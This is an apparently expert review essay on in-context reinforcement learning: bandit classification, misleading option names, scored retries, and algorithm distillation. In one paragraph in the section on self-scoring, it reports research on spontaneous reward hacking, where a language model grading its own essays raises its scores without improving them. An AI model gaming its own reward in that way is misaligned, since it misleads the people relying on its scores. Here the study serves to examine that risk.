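*LLMs Are In-Context Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) turns classification into a contextual bandit task, in which the best choice depends on a situation that changes every round. In one dataset, Banking77, the model reads a bank customer's message, such as "It declined my transfer", and has to name the customer's intent. There are 77 possible labels, and the prompt doesn't list them. After each answer, the model sees a line of text indicating whether it was right, but if it was wrong, the model doesn't see the correct label.

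The other four datasets had between 6 and 150 labels. The models, all from 2024, were Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3.5-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B and several sizes of Qwen2.5.

The simplest method kept all past messages, answers and verdicts in the prompt, in order. After 10,000 Banking77 messages, Llama's accuracy on separate test messages had fallen from 17 to 10 per cent, and it was using only a few of the 77 labels. Monea and colleagues blame a lack of exploration and difficulty learning from wrong answers. These two problems probably make each other worse. Small models tend to copy whatever appears often in the prompt, as Schmied and colleagues found with Gemma 2, so a wrong answer can make the same answer more likely next time, even though the prompt marks it as wrong.

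The repaired method discards wrong answers. For each new message, it also fills the prompt with a fresh random sample of the messages that the model classified correctly, including each with probability 0.1. After 2,000 correct answers, the prompt would hold about 200 of them. The changing samples vary the model's guesses, which serves as exploration. With this method, Llama's accuracy rose from 17 to 66 per cent on Banking77, and from 25 to 81 per cent on CLINC150, which has 150 labels. It reached 85 and 94 per cent when every message in the prompt had its correct label.

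The table gives Llama's final accuracy when the prompt contained different parts of the history.

| Contents of the prompt | Banking77, full history | Banking77, random samples | CLINC150, full history | CLINC150, random samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 65% | 66% | 84% | 81% |
| All answers, true verdicts | 18% | 46% | 17% | 58% |
| All answers, reversed verdicts | 10% | 28% | 10% | 45% |
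| All answers, no verdicts | 3% | 31% | 6% | 39% |
| Wrong answers only | 6% | 21% | 8% | 21% |
| Accuracy at the start | 15% | 17% | 9% | 25% |

Discarding wrong answers helped more than randomly sampling the history. With only right answers, the full history worked about as well as random samples of it, provided that a high sampling temperature supplied the randomness. Random sampling reached only 46 and 58 per cent when wrong answers were left in.

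A message paired with an answer marked "right" is a labelled example. Once the program has removed the wrong answers, every verdict in the prompt is the same, so the verdicts no longer help the model tell good answers from bad. The model is learning from worked examples, as GPT-3 did in 2020, and the program uses the rewards to select them. Monea and colleagues give much the same explanation. Their system as a whole learns from rewards, but mostly because the program filters the answers.

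The rows with all answers are a better test of the model itself. With random samples, Llama scored 18 percentage points higher with true verdicts than with reversed ones on Banking77 and 13 points higher on CLINC150, so it made some use of the verdicts. The comparison isn't exact, because each run built its own history, and a run with reversed verdicts also accumulates more wrong answers.

Llama also gained 14 points on each dataset without any verdicts, about a quarter of what the repaired method gained. Its output was restricted to permitted labels, so even unscored answers would gradually build up a list of them in the prompt, and Llama could then use the labels' meanings to choose better answers.

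### The same task with numbers as labels

To keep the labels' meanings from helping the models, Monea and colleagues replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers from 1000 upward, so "declined transfer" might become 1043. With these labels, the models no longer improved at all without rewards, so whatever they learned here depended on the rewards.

With the filter and random samples, Llama rose from 2 to 35 per cent on Banking77, from near zero to 16 per cent on CLINC150, and from 3 to 84 per cent on TREC, which has only six labels. With the full unfiltered history, Llama, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemini learned nothing on Banking77 or CLINC150. Without help from the names or the filter, the verdicts weren't enough for these models to learn from.

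The main obstacle was probably finding right answers. With 150 labels, 10,000 random guesses yield about 67 right answers, fewer than one per label. Meaningful labels make right answers easier to find, because the model can often guess the intent from its name. Gemini's results fit this explanation. On Banking77 with number labels, it reached 21 per cent, but when the prompt also gave examples of which number went with which intent, it started at 44 per cent and reached 79.

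Accuracy can collapse even when the history is filtered. To reduce computation, Monea and colleagues tried keeping eight growing prompts and picking one at random for each message. For Llama on Banking77, this method processed 190 times fewer tokens and worked almost as well. With Phi-3.5-mini, one of the eight prompts drifted toward a single label, its answers spread to the other prompts, and accuracy collapsed. Phi needed at least 32 prompts to avoid this.

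### Option names that help or mislead

In *Semantic Bandits* (August 2026), Austin, Suleman and Cheung returned to a very simple bandit and changed only the names of the options. Over ten turns, the model chooses among three options, which pay 75, 50 and 25 points. In the main version the payouts never vary, so trying each option once reveals all three payouts. The prompt lists how often the model has tried each option and that option's average reward.

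The names were of four types:

- ranks, such as "Highest Reward" and "Lowest Reward"
- words of praise or criticism, such as "excellent" and "awful"
- names that call on knowledge of the world, such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert" for a farmer choosing a field, or garments for a shop that knows the customer's climate
- random characters, such as "f4tjo5"

With helpful names, the best-sounding option pays the most. With misleading names, the best-sounding and worst-sounding options swap places.

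Austin and colleagues scale regret so that a score of 1 means always choosing the worst option, which loses 50 points on each of ten turns, or 500 in total. Trying each option once and then staying with the best loses 0 + 25 + 50 = 75 points, for a score of 75/500 = 0.15. UCB also scores exactly 0.15, so its regret equals the loss from trying each option once. A player who trusts the options' names completely scores 0 when the names help and 1 when they mislead.

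The table gives regret with helpful names first and misleading names second.

| Scenario and names | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1 32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, ranks | 0.00 / 0.79 | 0.04 / 0.79 | 0.13 / 0.27 |
| Bandit, praise or criticism | 0.09 / 0.29 | 0.28 / 0.51 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| Bandit, random characters | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Farm, types of land | 0.10 / 0.28 | 0.01 / 0.97 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
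| Clothing, garments | 0.04 / 0.86 | 0.07 / 0.91 | 0.07 / 0.56 |
| Clothing, random characters | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

With random characters, Qwen3 and Gemini did about as well as UCB. They can evidently learn from rewards in this task, but rank names alone stopped Qwen3 from doing so. OLMo's 0.47 with random characters is close to the 0.5 expected from picking one option at random and staying with it. OLMo tried an average of only 1.2 options in ten turns.

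The sum of the two numbers in each pair also gives a rough estimate of how much the rewards mattered. Suppose a player ignores the rewards and chooses by name alone. Each time it picks the best-sounding option, it loses no points if the names are helpful and 50 if they are misleading. The reverse holds for the worst-sounding option, and the middle option loses 25 points either way, so the two regrets add up to 1. For a player who tries every option once and then picks the best, they add up to 0.30.

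OLMo's sums are 0.98 for both the farm and the garments, so its rewards had almost no net effect there. Qwen3's sum is 0.90 for the garments and 0.79 for the ranks. Gemini's is 0.63 for the garments and close to 0.30 in most other cases. Each figure is an average of only ten runs, so small differences are not reliable.

### Whether trusting the names is a mistake

Austin and colleagues count any influence of the names as a departure from correct play, since only the rewards are relevant in a classical bandit. This seems too strict, because names are usually informative and a sensible player should try an option called "Highest Reward" first. If it gives 25 points, that doesn't contradict the name, because the player doesn't know what the other options give. When the names are helpful, trusting them also beats UCB.

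The better criticism is that the models rarely checked the other options. Trying both of them once loses at most 75 points in total, while staying with the worst option for ten turns loses 500. Skipping the check scores higher on average only if the player is at least about 85 per cent sure that the best-sounding option is the best rather than the worst.

One of Gemini's runs shows a failure that this defence doesn't cover, in which an item's name outweighed the rewards already observed. The customer lived in a cold climate, but in the misleading version the best item was a tank top. By the seventh turn, a flannel shirt had earned 25 points twice and a T-shirt had earned 50 points at least four times. Gemini then chose the flannel shirt again, writing that flannel suits the climate better and so its true average might be higher. It also dismissed the untried tank top as a poor candidate for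 exploration.

Gemini's lead over the other two models may be partly due to the set-up, because it could reason at any length while Qwen3 and OLMo were limited to 150 tokens. Gemini did worse with five options. Its regret with misleading ranks in the bandit scenario rose from 0.27 to 0.60, and it tried fewer than three of the five options.

Increasing model size helped only up to a point. Qwen3-8B hardly explored, even with random characters. The 14B model did about as well as the 32B model with random characters and had lower regret with misleading ranks (0.49 against 0.79).

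In this small task, instructions reduced Qwen3's regret when the ranks were misleading. A warning that the names might be misleading cut it from 0.79 to 0.47, and adding "Make sure to explore" cut it to about 0.25. With helpful ranks, the same additions raised its regret from 0 to about 0.17. Exploring adds roughly that much regret, so the instructions mostly made Qwen3 behave like a player without prior knowledge. Akke and colleagues' instruction to explore had no such effect on newer models, but their tasks had hundreds or thousands of candidates instead of three.

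### Negative rewards and exploration

Austin and colleagues also subtracted 100 from every payout, giving −25, −50 and −75. The gaps between the options stay the same, so UCB makes the same choices once it has tried each option. The language models, however, explored far more than they did with the original payouts. With misleading ranks in the bandit scenario, regret fell from 0.79 to 0.17 for Qwen3, from 0.79 to 0.28 for OLMo and from 0.27 to 0.18 for Gemini. In the farm scenario with random characters, OLMo tried an average of 2.8 options, up from 1.4.

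A second experiment located the change more precisely. The program always chose the best-sounding option as the model's first choice, then returned a reward between −2 and 2, in steps of 0.1. Qwen3 and OLMo were much more likely to try something else on the next turn when the reward was below zero. Gemini showed this effect only with the garments. The size of the reward had no consistent effect.

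Austin and colleagues suggest that a model's response to a reward depends on a scale learned from its training text, where a negative number usually means something went wrong. The Rescorla-Wagner model gives a simpler explanation if every untried option starts with a value of 0. A positive reward raises the first option's value above the others, so a greedy player never tries another. A negative reward lowers it below 0, so the player goes on to try all the other options.

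Dividing the positive payouts by 100 also increased exploration, which complicates this account, and Qwen3's regret with misleading ranks fell from 0.79 to 0.42. A greedy learner would not change, since 0.25 is above 0 just as 25 is. A softmax learner would explore more, because smaller values make its choices more random, but its behaviour should change gradually around zero, whereas Qwen3's and OLMo's changed abruptly.

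The prompt may also contribute. Its template has a slot for every option's average reward. If the program filled that slot with 0 for untried options, they would look better than an option with a negative average, and the model could prefer them without any expectation from training. Repeating the test with the slot left blank would settle this.

Whatever the cause, the reward scale can affect how well a model seems to explore. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used rewards of 0 and 1. A reward of −1 for failure might reduce suffix failures in that task, and this would be easy to test.

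### Scores for written answers

*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) tested rewards for whole written answers, whereas in the tasks so far the model picks from a fixed set. The model attempts a task, receives a numerical score, and tries again with all its earlier attempts and scores in the prompt. From one attempt to the next, the prompt alternates between an instruction to write something completely different from everything so far and an instruction to give the best answer that the earlier scores suggest. In another version, the model chooses which of the two to do.

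The comparison methods use the extra attempts differently. Best-of-N makes independent attempts and keeps the best. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its own answer in words and revises it. In Reflexion, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, which it can use in the next attempt.

| Task and model | Scored retries | Best-of-N | Self-Refine | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, GPT-4.1, problems solved | 90% | 49% | 47% | 44% |
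| ScienceWorld, GPT-4.1 mini, points out of 100 | 88 | 75 | 83 | 74 |
| AIME mathematics, Qwen3-32B, problems solved | 47% | not reported | 43% | 33% |
| HMMT mathematics, Qwen3-32B, problems solved | 33% | not reported | 17% | 23% |
| Abstracts of unseen papers, GPT-4.1 mini, overlap | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

In the Game of 24, the model has to make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. ScienceWorld is a text-based game in which an agent carries out science experiments and earns points for completing steps. Song and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write short stories in which each of four paragraphs had to end with a given sentence. A language model judge chose the stories from scored retries over Reflexion's 59 per cent of the time and over Best-of-N's 94 per cent.

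The gains in mathematics were less consistent. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B solved 80 per cent of the AIME problems with scored retries and 83 per cent with Self-Refine. Phi-4 solved 13 per cent of the HMMT problems with each of the three methods.

The 90 per cent figure for the Game of 24 counts a problem as solved if any of the 50 attempts was right, which favours methods that avoid repeating the same attempt. Best-of-N's attempts are independent, so they can repeat the same mistake many times. With scored retries, the model sees its earlier attempts and is regularly told to do something different. The gap between 90 and 49 per cent therefore doesn't by itself show that the scores helped.

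### Controls for repeated attempts

Song and colleagues ran several controls to separate the effect of the scores from that of repetition. Performance dropped when they set all scores to 0 and when they kept only the last three attempts in the prompt. It was also clearly worse when they removed the scores and only asked for a different answer each time. With scores, always asking for the best answer worked as well as alternating between asking for the best answer and asking for a different one.

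The test with different answers and no scores rules out variety as the whole explanation. But it removes both the scores and the instruction to the model to improve on its earlier attempts, so the loss of either could explain the drop.

Setting every score to 0 keeps the instructions but makes even good attempts look worthless. This might lead the model to abandon a promising approach that it would have kept if it had seen no scores. A better control would shuffle the true scores among the attempts, so that the prompt has the same attempts and scores and only their pairing is wrong.

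Kwon and colleagues came closer to this by testing random and reversed scores, which mostly had little effect. They also report that shuffled or corrupted attempts helped as much as real ones, and that instructions to explore, exploit or reason about the rewards made little difference. If corrupted attempts help, a rising performance curve is weak evidence that a model has learned from what it tried, and even weaker evidence that it has learned from its scores.

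Both studies may still be right about their own tasks. GPT-4.1 is probably a stronger model than most of those that Kwon and colleagues tested, and the scores it received in the Game of 24 were unusually informative because each step of a solution was scored separately. In one of Song and colleagues' example prompts, an attempt to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13 adds 9 and 10 to get 19, subtracts 13 to get 6, and then adds 4 to get 10. The first two steps each score 3, meaning that 24 is still within reach, and the last scores 0. The model only has to keep the first two steps and multiply 6 by 4. A single score for the whole attempt would not have shown which step was wrong.

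The test with unseen papers tries to rule out prior knowledge. GPT-4.1 mini received the titles of 30 papers and had to reproduce their abstracts, which it could not have remembered because the papers were published after its training data ended. The score was ROUGE-recall, roughly the share of the true abstract's wording that appears in the model's version. Scored retries reached 0.59 after 200 rounds, while the best of 1,024 independent attempts reached 0.44.

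The scores probably did help here, but perhaps only by leading the model to write longer abstracts with more varied vocabulary, which can raise recall because recall doesn't penalise extra words. The model would then have learned from reward without uncovering the papers' content. A limit on length would distinguish between these two explanations. The test also needs a run of 200 retries with shuffled scores, since repeated requests for something different could lengthen the abstracts on their own.

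Song and colleagues isolated the effect of scores most cleanly by keeping Qwen3-32B's earlier stories fixed, assigning each a random score of 1 or 10, and measuring each component's attention to each story. Attention varied with the score in 597 of the model's 2,048 components, compared with about 102 expected by chance. The scores therefore affect how the model processes its earlier stories, but the test didn't measure whether they improve the next one.

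### When the model scores itself

In the Game of 24 and the story task, GPT-4.1 also produced the scores, using a different prompt, so no outside information entered the loop. The model can still improve, because judging whether 4 and 6 can make 24 is easier than solving the whole puzzle. The scores give it a judgement that it could already make but hadn't used while writing its answer.

A self-generated score can still drive in-context reinforcement learning, since the model may use the number in the same way whatever its source. But the gain then comes from spending extra computation to draw on knowledge the model already has, whereas the model can learn something new about the task from an outside score. Best-of-N used the true result to choose its best attempt, but it had no step-by-step scores to guide new attempts.

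A model that scores its own output can also learn to raise its scores without improving the output. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) examines this risk with essays that one language model writes and grades over repeated rounds. It defines reward hacking as a significant gap between the model's scores and human ratings based on the same criteria.

The Game of 24 result avoids this problem because a program checked the final arithmetic. The story results are more exposed to it, because GPT-4.1 scored the stories' coherence against a fixed passage about a quiet morning and the final comparison also relied on a language model. That comparison used a different prompt and judged stories in pairs, which reduces the overlap, but both judgements may still reward qualities that human readers don't value.

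### A design that isolates the reward

The cleanest test gives the model a fixed history and changes only which rewards go with which choices. Suppose a prompt lists three choices of option A and three of option B, in mixed order. In one version the A lines show high rewards and the B lines low ones, and in the other the rewards are swapped. The model then makes one new choice, and the experimenter repeats this many times:

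effect of the rewards = (share choosing A when A paid more) − (share choosing A when B paid more)

effect of the names = (average of the two shares) − 0.5

If the model chooses A 90 per cent of the time in the first version and 30 per cent in the second, the rewards shift its choices by 60 percentage points and the names shift them by 10. A preference for A's name raises both shares, so it largely cancels out of the estimate for rewards. If one option always comes first in the prompt, the estimate for names also includes the effect of position, so the order should vary too.

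For written answers, the experimenter can hold the earlier attempts fixed, as Kwon and colleagues did, and compare the answer the model writes next when those attempts are shown with their true scores and when the scores are shuffled. Judging only the new answer, instead of the best so far, removes the advantage of trying many different things. The scores should come from a rule or person outside the model.

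Fixed histories can't show whether a model explores well, because the experimenter has made all the earlier choices. For full runs, a useful control is a yoked copy of the model, which receives the same sequence of rewards as the original whatever it chooses. Both see equally many successes, but only the original can learn which choices produce them.

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) uses this design to study training that changes a model's weights. Over eight pairs, the models whose answers earned the rewards gave one particular answer in 4,039 of 4,096 episodes, while their twins gave it in 634. This shows a limitation of the design, since the twins received the same rewards but had very different histories of answers. The study therefore added a control that replayed the practised answers without their rewards. An in-context version would need the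 same control, because the model could copy earlier answers.

Each test should use both positive and negative rewards, since the sign alone changed how much Qwen3 and OLMo explored. The wording about who made the earlier choices should stay the same throughout, because it can affect decisions by itself. The task should be new enough that the model can't recognise the experiment and work out the expected result.

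## Algorithm distillation: training a transformer on another learner's history

The language models in the earlier sections acquired whatever ability they have to learn from rewards mostly as a by-product of other training. Algorithm distillation trains for that ability directly. A transformer learns to predict the actions that other agents took while they were learning, and then reproduces their improvement on new tasks. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method with small four-layer transformers trained on no text. Schmied and colleagues applied the same idea to a language model when they fine-tuned Gemma 2 on runs of UCB.

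### From learning histories to a transformer

Dark Room is one of the simplest tasks Laskin and colleagues used. An agent starts in the middle of a 9 × 9 grid in which one unmarked cell is the goal. It sees only its own coordinates, can step in four directions or stay put, and gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends on the goal. After 20 steps it returns to the middle and tries again with the same goal.

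The method has four steps:

1. Train a separate agent on each of many tasks (here, different goal cells) with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which updates that agent's weights. This is the source algorithm.
2. Save every observation, action and reward in order, from the agent's first random moves to its last skilled ones. The result is a learning history.
3. Train one transformer on long stretches of these histories to predict the agent's next action from everything before it.
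4. Fix the transformer's weights and let it act in a new task, starting with an empty input. Its own observations, actions and rewards fill the input, and the oldest ones drop out when there is no more room.

Papers on this method call each 20-step attempt an episode, although the input holds several of them.

The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

loss = − Σₙ Σₜ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The sums run over all tasks n and all steps t. P is the probability the transformer gives the source agent's actual action aₜ, based on the current observation oₜ and the history hₜ₋₁ of earlier observations, actions and rewards. In Dark Room, which has five moves, a step adds 1.61 to the loss if the transformer gives each move a probability of 0.2, and 0.11 if it gives the actual move a probability of 0.9. Language models train on the same kind of loss, with tokens in place of actions. Rewards appear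 only in the history, so the loss does not favour actions that earn more.

### Why predicting a learner produces a learner

Early in a history, the source agent moves almost at random, so no predictor can achieve a loss far below 1.61 per step. Later, the agent heads for the goal, and a model that can infer the goal's location from earlier attempts can easily predict the agent's moves. The transformer therefore lowers its loss by using the rewards and routes in its input.

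A model that only repeated the agent's recent behaviour would get much of this benefit, but it would miss the agent's improvement from one attempt to the next. Suppose a source agent has reached the goal in 4 of its last 10 attempts, and agents at that stage typically reach it in 5 of the next 10. The transformer predicts best by imitating a slightly better player than the one in its input. When the transformer acts for itself, the input contains its own attempts instead of the source agent's. If it has succeeded in 4 of 10, it plays like an agent that succeeds in 5 of 10. Those better attempts enter the input, so its next attempts improve again.

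The input has to be long enough to show such a change. A single attempt shows little about how the source agent improves, and a transformer that sees only the current attempt loses track of the goal's location each time it returns to the middle of the grid for a new attempt. Laskin and colleagues varied the input length in a grid task. Learning began to appear when the input held about one attempt, because at the start of a new attempt the input still contained most of the previous one. Near-optimal learning required an input that held two to four attempts.

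### Why copying an expert is not enough

Laskin and colleagues compared the method with expert distillation, which uses the same transformer and the same long inputs but trains only on records of agents that have finished learning. These agents go straight to the goal, so a transformer can learn from their records to repeat a good route that is already in the input. But in a new task the input starts empty and the transformer has to search, and the records contain no examples of searching or recovering from failure.

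The expert-trained transformer's performance stayed flat or got worse over repeated attempts in Dark Room, a larger version of Dark Room, and the water maze. Performance improved slightly in the key-and-door task, where the agent starts each attempt at a random place, sometimes near the key.

In another test, Laskin and colleagues began each transformer's input with part of a source agent's history, taken from anywhere between near-random and near-expert play. The expert-trained transformer stayed at roughly the level it was shown. The transformer trained on learning histories improved until it was close to optimal, and it did so sooner when the history showed better play.

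### The bandit, the grids and the water maze

The bandit experiment had ten arms and 100 choices, with UCB as the source algorithm. The rewards were on odd-numbered arms 95 per cent of the time during training, and on even-numbered arms equally often in the test. The distilled transformer did nearly as well as UCB even after this switch. RL², an earlier meta-reinforcement learning method, did well on the training mix but not after the switch. The expert-trained transformer did poorly on both, though it beat random choice on the training mix.

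The other tasks require the agent to find something it can't see.

| Task | What the agent has to find | Steps per attempt | Rewards | Learning histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | one cell in a 9 × 9 grid | 20 | 1 for each step on the cell | 2,000 |
| Dark Room (Hard) | one cell in a 17 × 17 grid | 20 | 1, once | 2,000 |
| Dark Key-to-Door | a key, then a door, in a 9 × 9 grid | 50 | 1 for the key, 1 for the door | 2,000 |
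| Watermaze | a hidden platform in a 3D arena, seen as images | 50 | 1 for reaching it | 4,000 |

The transformer improved over repeated attempts in all four tasks. Laskin and colleagues used RL², trained for a billion steps, as an approximate upper limit on performance. The distilled transformer matched RL²'s final performance in the grid tasks and came within 13 per cent of it in the water maze. These results come from 100 runs per task, with five separately trained transformers.

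### Learning faster than the source

The transformer needed far fewer steps on a new task than the source algorithm it was trained to imitate, partly because of how the source agents trained. In the grid tasks, 100 copies of an agent practised the same task at once and pooled what they learned. Laskin and colleagues saved each copy's history separately, so each history contains only one copy's steps, even though that copy improved using the experience of all 100. A transformer trained on these histories learns to improve at that pace from a single stream of experience.

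Leaving attempts out of the training histories produced the same speed-up without parallel copies of the source agent. A separate agent practised each of 2,048 key-and-door tasks for 2,000 attempts, and only every tenth attempt was kept. In the shortened histories, the agents appeared to master their tasks in 200 attempts, and the transformer trained on these histories learned much faster than the source agents had.

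The transformer can keep up because a single reward in these tasks shows where the goal is, while an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm needs many small weight updates to turn that information into a reliable route. Leaving out attempts should work less well when rewards are noisy. If a source agent tries an arm 1,000 times before settling on it and the experimenter keeps only every tenth try, the transformer learns to settle after 100 tries, which may be too few to justify the choice.

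The comparison also counts only the steps taken in the new task. The source agent starts each task with random weights, while the transformer has already trained on the histories of 2,048 similar tasks, and producing those histories took about four million attempts. The transformer's speed is useful only to someone with many similar tasks to solve. The source agents also ended up performing slightly better than the transformer.

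### The cost of learning histories

For harder tasks, the computing time needed to collect the histories becomes a serious obstacle. For *XLand-100B*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024) collected histories for 28,876 grid tasks with hidden rules, such as a rule that two objects placed side by side turn into a third. This took 50,000 GPU hours, or nearly six years on a single graphics processor.

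After training on a simpler set of 10,000 tasks, the distilled transformer improved modestly on 1,024 unseen tasks, with its average reward rising from about 0.28 to 0.4 over 500 attempts. The source agents in that set ended at 0.915 on their own tasks. When trained on the larger set, the transformer improved sooner but reached about the same final reward.

The transformer also struggled with the more complex tasks from its own training data, so unfamiliar tasks can't be the whole problem. It may have seen too little of each history. The input length in that test was 1,024, less than 1 per cent of a history of 121,856 steps, and a window that short may show hardly any improvement. Many of the histories also started at a high reward, because Nikulin and colleagues had first trained the source agent on 65,000 tasks to help it solve the harder ones.

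Run and Ding call the distribution of histories the critical design variable in this kind of training. Researchers can design that distribution instead of waiting for agents to learn. In *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) created artificial histories by adding random moves to those of an agent that could already do the task. Each history began with only random moves, and their share fell step by step to zero, so the record looked like that of an agent gradually learning. Transformers trained on these records learned to find unseen goals in Dark Room, the key-and-door task and the water maze.

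The demonstrator doesn't have to be good. In a second set of experiments, Zisman and colleagues always kept the noise above zero, and the transformer clearly outperformed the best play in its training data.

| Task | Best play in the data | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 6.36 | 14.08 |
| Key-to-Door | 1.0 | 1.74 |
| Watermaze | 0.52 | 0.92 |

A likely reason is that random errors are spread across many different moves, so the right move is still the most common one in the data. But the demonstrator can be too weak. When it achieved only 15 per cent of the best possible score in the key-and-door task, the transformer learned to find the key but not the door, which was rarely reached in the data.

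Results also depended on the pace of the artificial improvement, and were best when it was spread over 2,000 attempts per task. At 200 attempts the data contained too little exploration, and at 4,000 or 10,000 the improvement within one input was probably too small for the transformer to detect. This supports the idea that the transformer learns from the change between attempts.

The method still needs a competent player for every training task. In the grid tasks, Zisman and colleagues used a program that knew where the goal was, but such a program is rarely available in practice. *Vintix* (2025) extends the noise method and uses it to train one model across several domains.

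### Long inputs

Doubling the input roughly quadruples the computation that attention needs, which is a problem for algorithm distillation because its input must contain several attempts. Even the grid tasks fit in the input only because their attempts are 20 to 50 steps long.

In *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026) replace most of the history with a summary. In Dark Room, the transformer keeps up to 25 recent steps in full. When that space is full, a second transformer compresses those steps and the previous summary into 15 vectors. The last five steps stay in full, and the process then repeats. Both networks train together to predict the source agent's actions, so the summary should hold information that helps with that prediction. Choosing an action took 81 per cent less computation than with standard algorithm distillation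 in Dark Room, 58 per cent less in the key-and-door task and 93 per cent less in simulated robot-arm tasks.

The clearest test of what the summary retains is an interrupted bandit, in which the player makes 50 choices, sits through a stretch of random actions with zero reward, and then makes 50 more choices with the same arms. A standard transformer with a short input lost its earlier results during the interruption and had to explore again. A long input avoided this when the interruption lasted 50 steps, as it had in training. With interruptions of 100 or 200 steps, the long-input transformer did much worse, while the recurrent version still matched UCB. A longer input therefore does not fully replace a good summary, at least when most of the input is irrelevant.

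The recurrent version also earned more reward than the standard one in both grid tasks. The comparison is somewhat unfair in the key-and-door task, because Ma and colleagues trained the recurrent version on about four times as many sequences. They say its main weakness is training stability, since errors have to pass back through many rounds of compression.

*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (October 2026) also tests memories of limited size. In its key-and-door task, success at the door rose from about 15 per cent on the first attempt to over 80 per cent on the ninth with nearly every type of memory. A version with its summary memory removed stayed near its first-attempt rate.

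### Keeping within a budget for mistakes

Trial and error is a poor way to learn when errors cause damage. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, November 2026) studies tasks in which a step can carry a cost as well as a reward, and a budget limits the total cost of each attempt. Earlier transformers trained on the histories of a cost-limited reinforcement learning algorithm had failed on some of these tasks: their reward stayed below zero in two running tasks, and a simulated car rarely reached its goal.

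Kwon, Moeini and colleagues replaced the source algorithm with a teacher designed by hand. The teacher starts by searching, and it searches more widely when more of the budget is left. After its first reward (or its first cost, in the running tasks), it switches to an expert that best uses what the search found. The transformer can learn from these histories how to search cautiously and how to act on the result, but someone has to design a new teacher for each kind of task.

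They also added a correction during the test. The network gets an extra output that predicts each action's immediate cost, and a program adjusts the action probabilities:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(−λ × predicted cost)

If two actions have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and predicted costs of 1 and 0, setting λ to 1 changes the probabilities to about 0.36 and 0.64. The value of λ starts at 0, rises after an attempt that exceeds the budget and falls after one that stays below it. The weights stay fixed, but λ changes outside the network's input, so this part of the adaptation isn't in-context learning.

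The corrected version had a lower average cost in all five environments and a lower final reward in four. The average cost hides important differences, for example in the two running tasks, where the cost comes from exceeding a hidden speed limit.

| Robot and method | Final reward | Attempts over budget | Average excess in those attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, no correction | 206.7 | 12% | 20 |
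| HalfCheetah, with correction | 218.5 | 16% | 13 |
| Ant, no correction | 350.9 | 36% | 6 |
| Ant, with correction | 286.4 | 18% | 12 |

In Ant, the network with the extra output had a lower average cost than the other network even when λ stayed at 0, and letting λ change raised its cost, so the correction isn't the reason for the lower cost. The method can't guarantee that an attempt stays within budget, since it predicts only the cost of the next step.

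### Unfamiliar partners and kitchens

A learning algorithm should be most useful in situations that its designers didn't anticipate. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a two-player cooking game. The transformer controlled one cook, and a partner with a fixed but unknown strategy controlled the other. The training histories came from games with 80 partners trained by reinforcement learning, whereas the test partners followed hand-written rules. Each test ran for 100 attempts.

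In familiar kitchens, the distilled transformer averaged 8.1 points, compared with 7.4 for a player that moved at random. In new kitchens it averaged 2.6, compared with 8.0 for random moves. Its scores hardly rose over the 100 attempts. Larger networks and longer inputs helped a little in some cases but didn't produce steady improvement.

Some of these flat curves mean little. In four of the six familiar kitchens, the most capable partners scored 35 to 40 points even when paired with random moves, so there was almost nothing left to learn. The harder kitchens are more informative. Wrong deliveries lose points, and in one of these kitchens the transformer averaged −7.9, while random moves scored 0. It evidently kept repeating behavior from training that was harmful there, despite the losses.

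A network trained on the same data to maximise reward did no better overall, so imitation alone doesn't explain the poor results. Jing and colleagues conclude that the models fail to identify what kind of partner they have.

### Recognising a task or learning it

This failure supports the objection that, in the successful cases, the transformer recognises a task rather than learning one. Moeini and colleagues suggest this of some early trained agents. In each of Laskin and colleagues' experiments, the tasks differ little except in where the reward is, so the transformer could have learned everything else during training.

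*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) uses tasks without rewards to distinguish two forms of recognition. A memorising predictor is based on the assumption that the current task is one of the training tasks, while a generalising predictor allows for any task from the family those tasks came from.

Memorising alone can't explain the results in Dark Room, because Zisman and colleagues trained a transformer on 65 of the 81 possible goals and it found the other 16. The key-and-door task has 6,561 versions, but it may not offer stronger evidence, because each version is just a pair of cells, one for the key and one for the door. Laskin and colleagues found no learning on test tasks after training on 1, 9 or 18 versions, some after 37 to 151, and the best results after 1,212 and 2,424. If they drew the versions at random, 1,212 would almost certainly include every cell as a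 key location and every cell as a door location, so the test versions would be new combinations of familiar locations. Eighteen versions would cover only about 16 of the 81 key locations.

Ma and colleagues offer a derivation that seems to confirm the objection. They show that a perfectly trained transformer chooses action a after history x with probability

P(a | x) = Σ P(task | x) × P(a | x, task)

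where the sum runs over all tasks. They interpret this as inferring the task and then acting as the source algorithm would in it. However, an ordinary learning algorithm isn't told which task it has, so its next action depends only on its own history. If the transformer sees that whole history, P(a | x, task) is the same for every task, and the formula reduces to P(a | x), the source algorithm itself. No recognition is necessary.

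Recognising the task becomes useful when the source's actions depend on information missing from the transformer's input. The missing information could be older attempts that no longer fit, attempts that the experimenter left out, the experience of 99 parallel copies, or a demonstrator's knowledge of the goal. Most of the successful versions have at least one of these gaps. The shortcuts that reduce the time and compute needed for algorithm distillation therefore also make it useful for the transformer to rely on recognising tasks.

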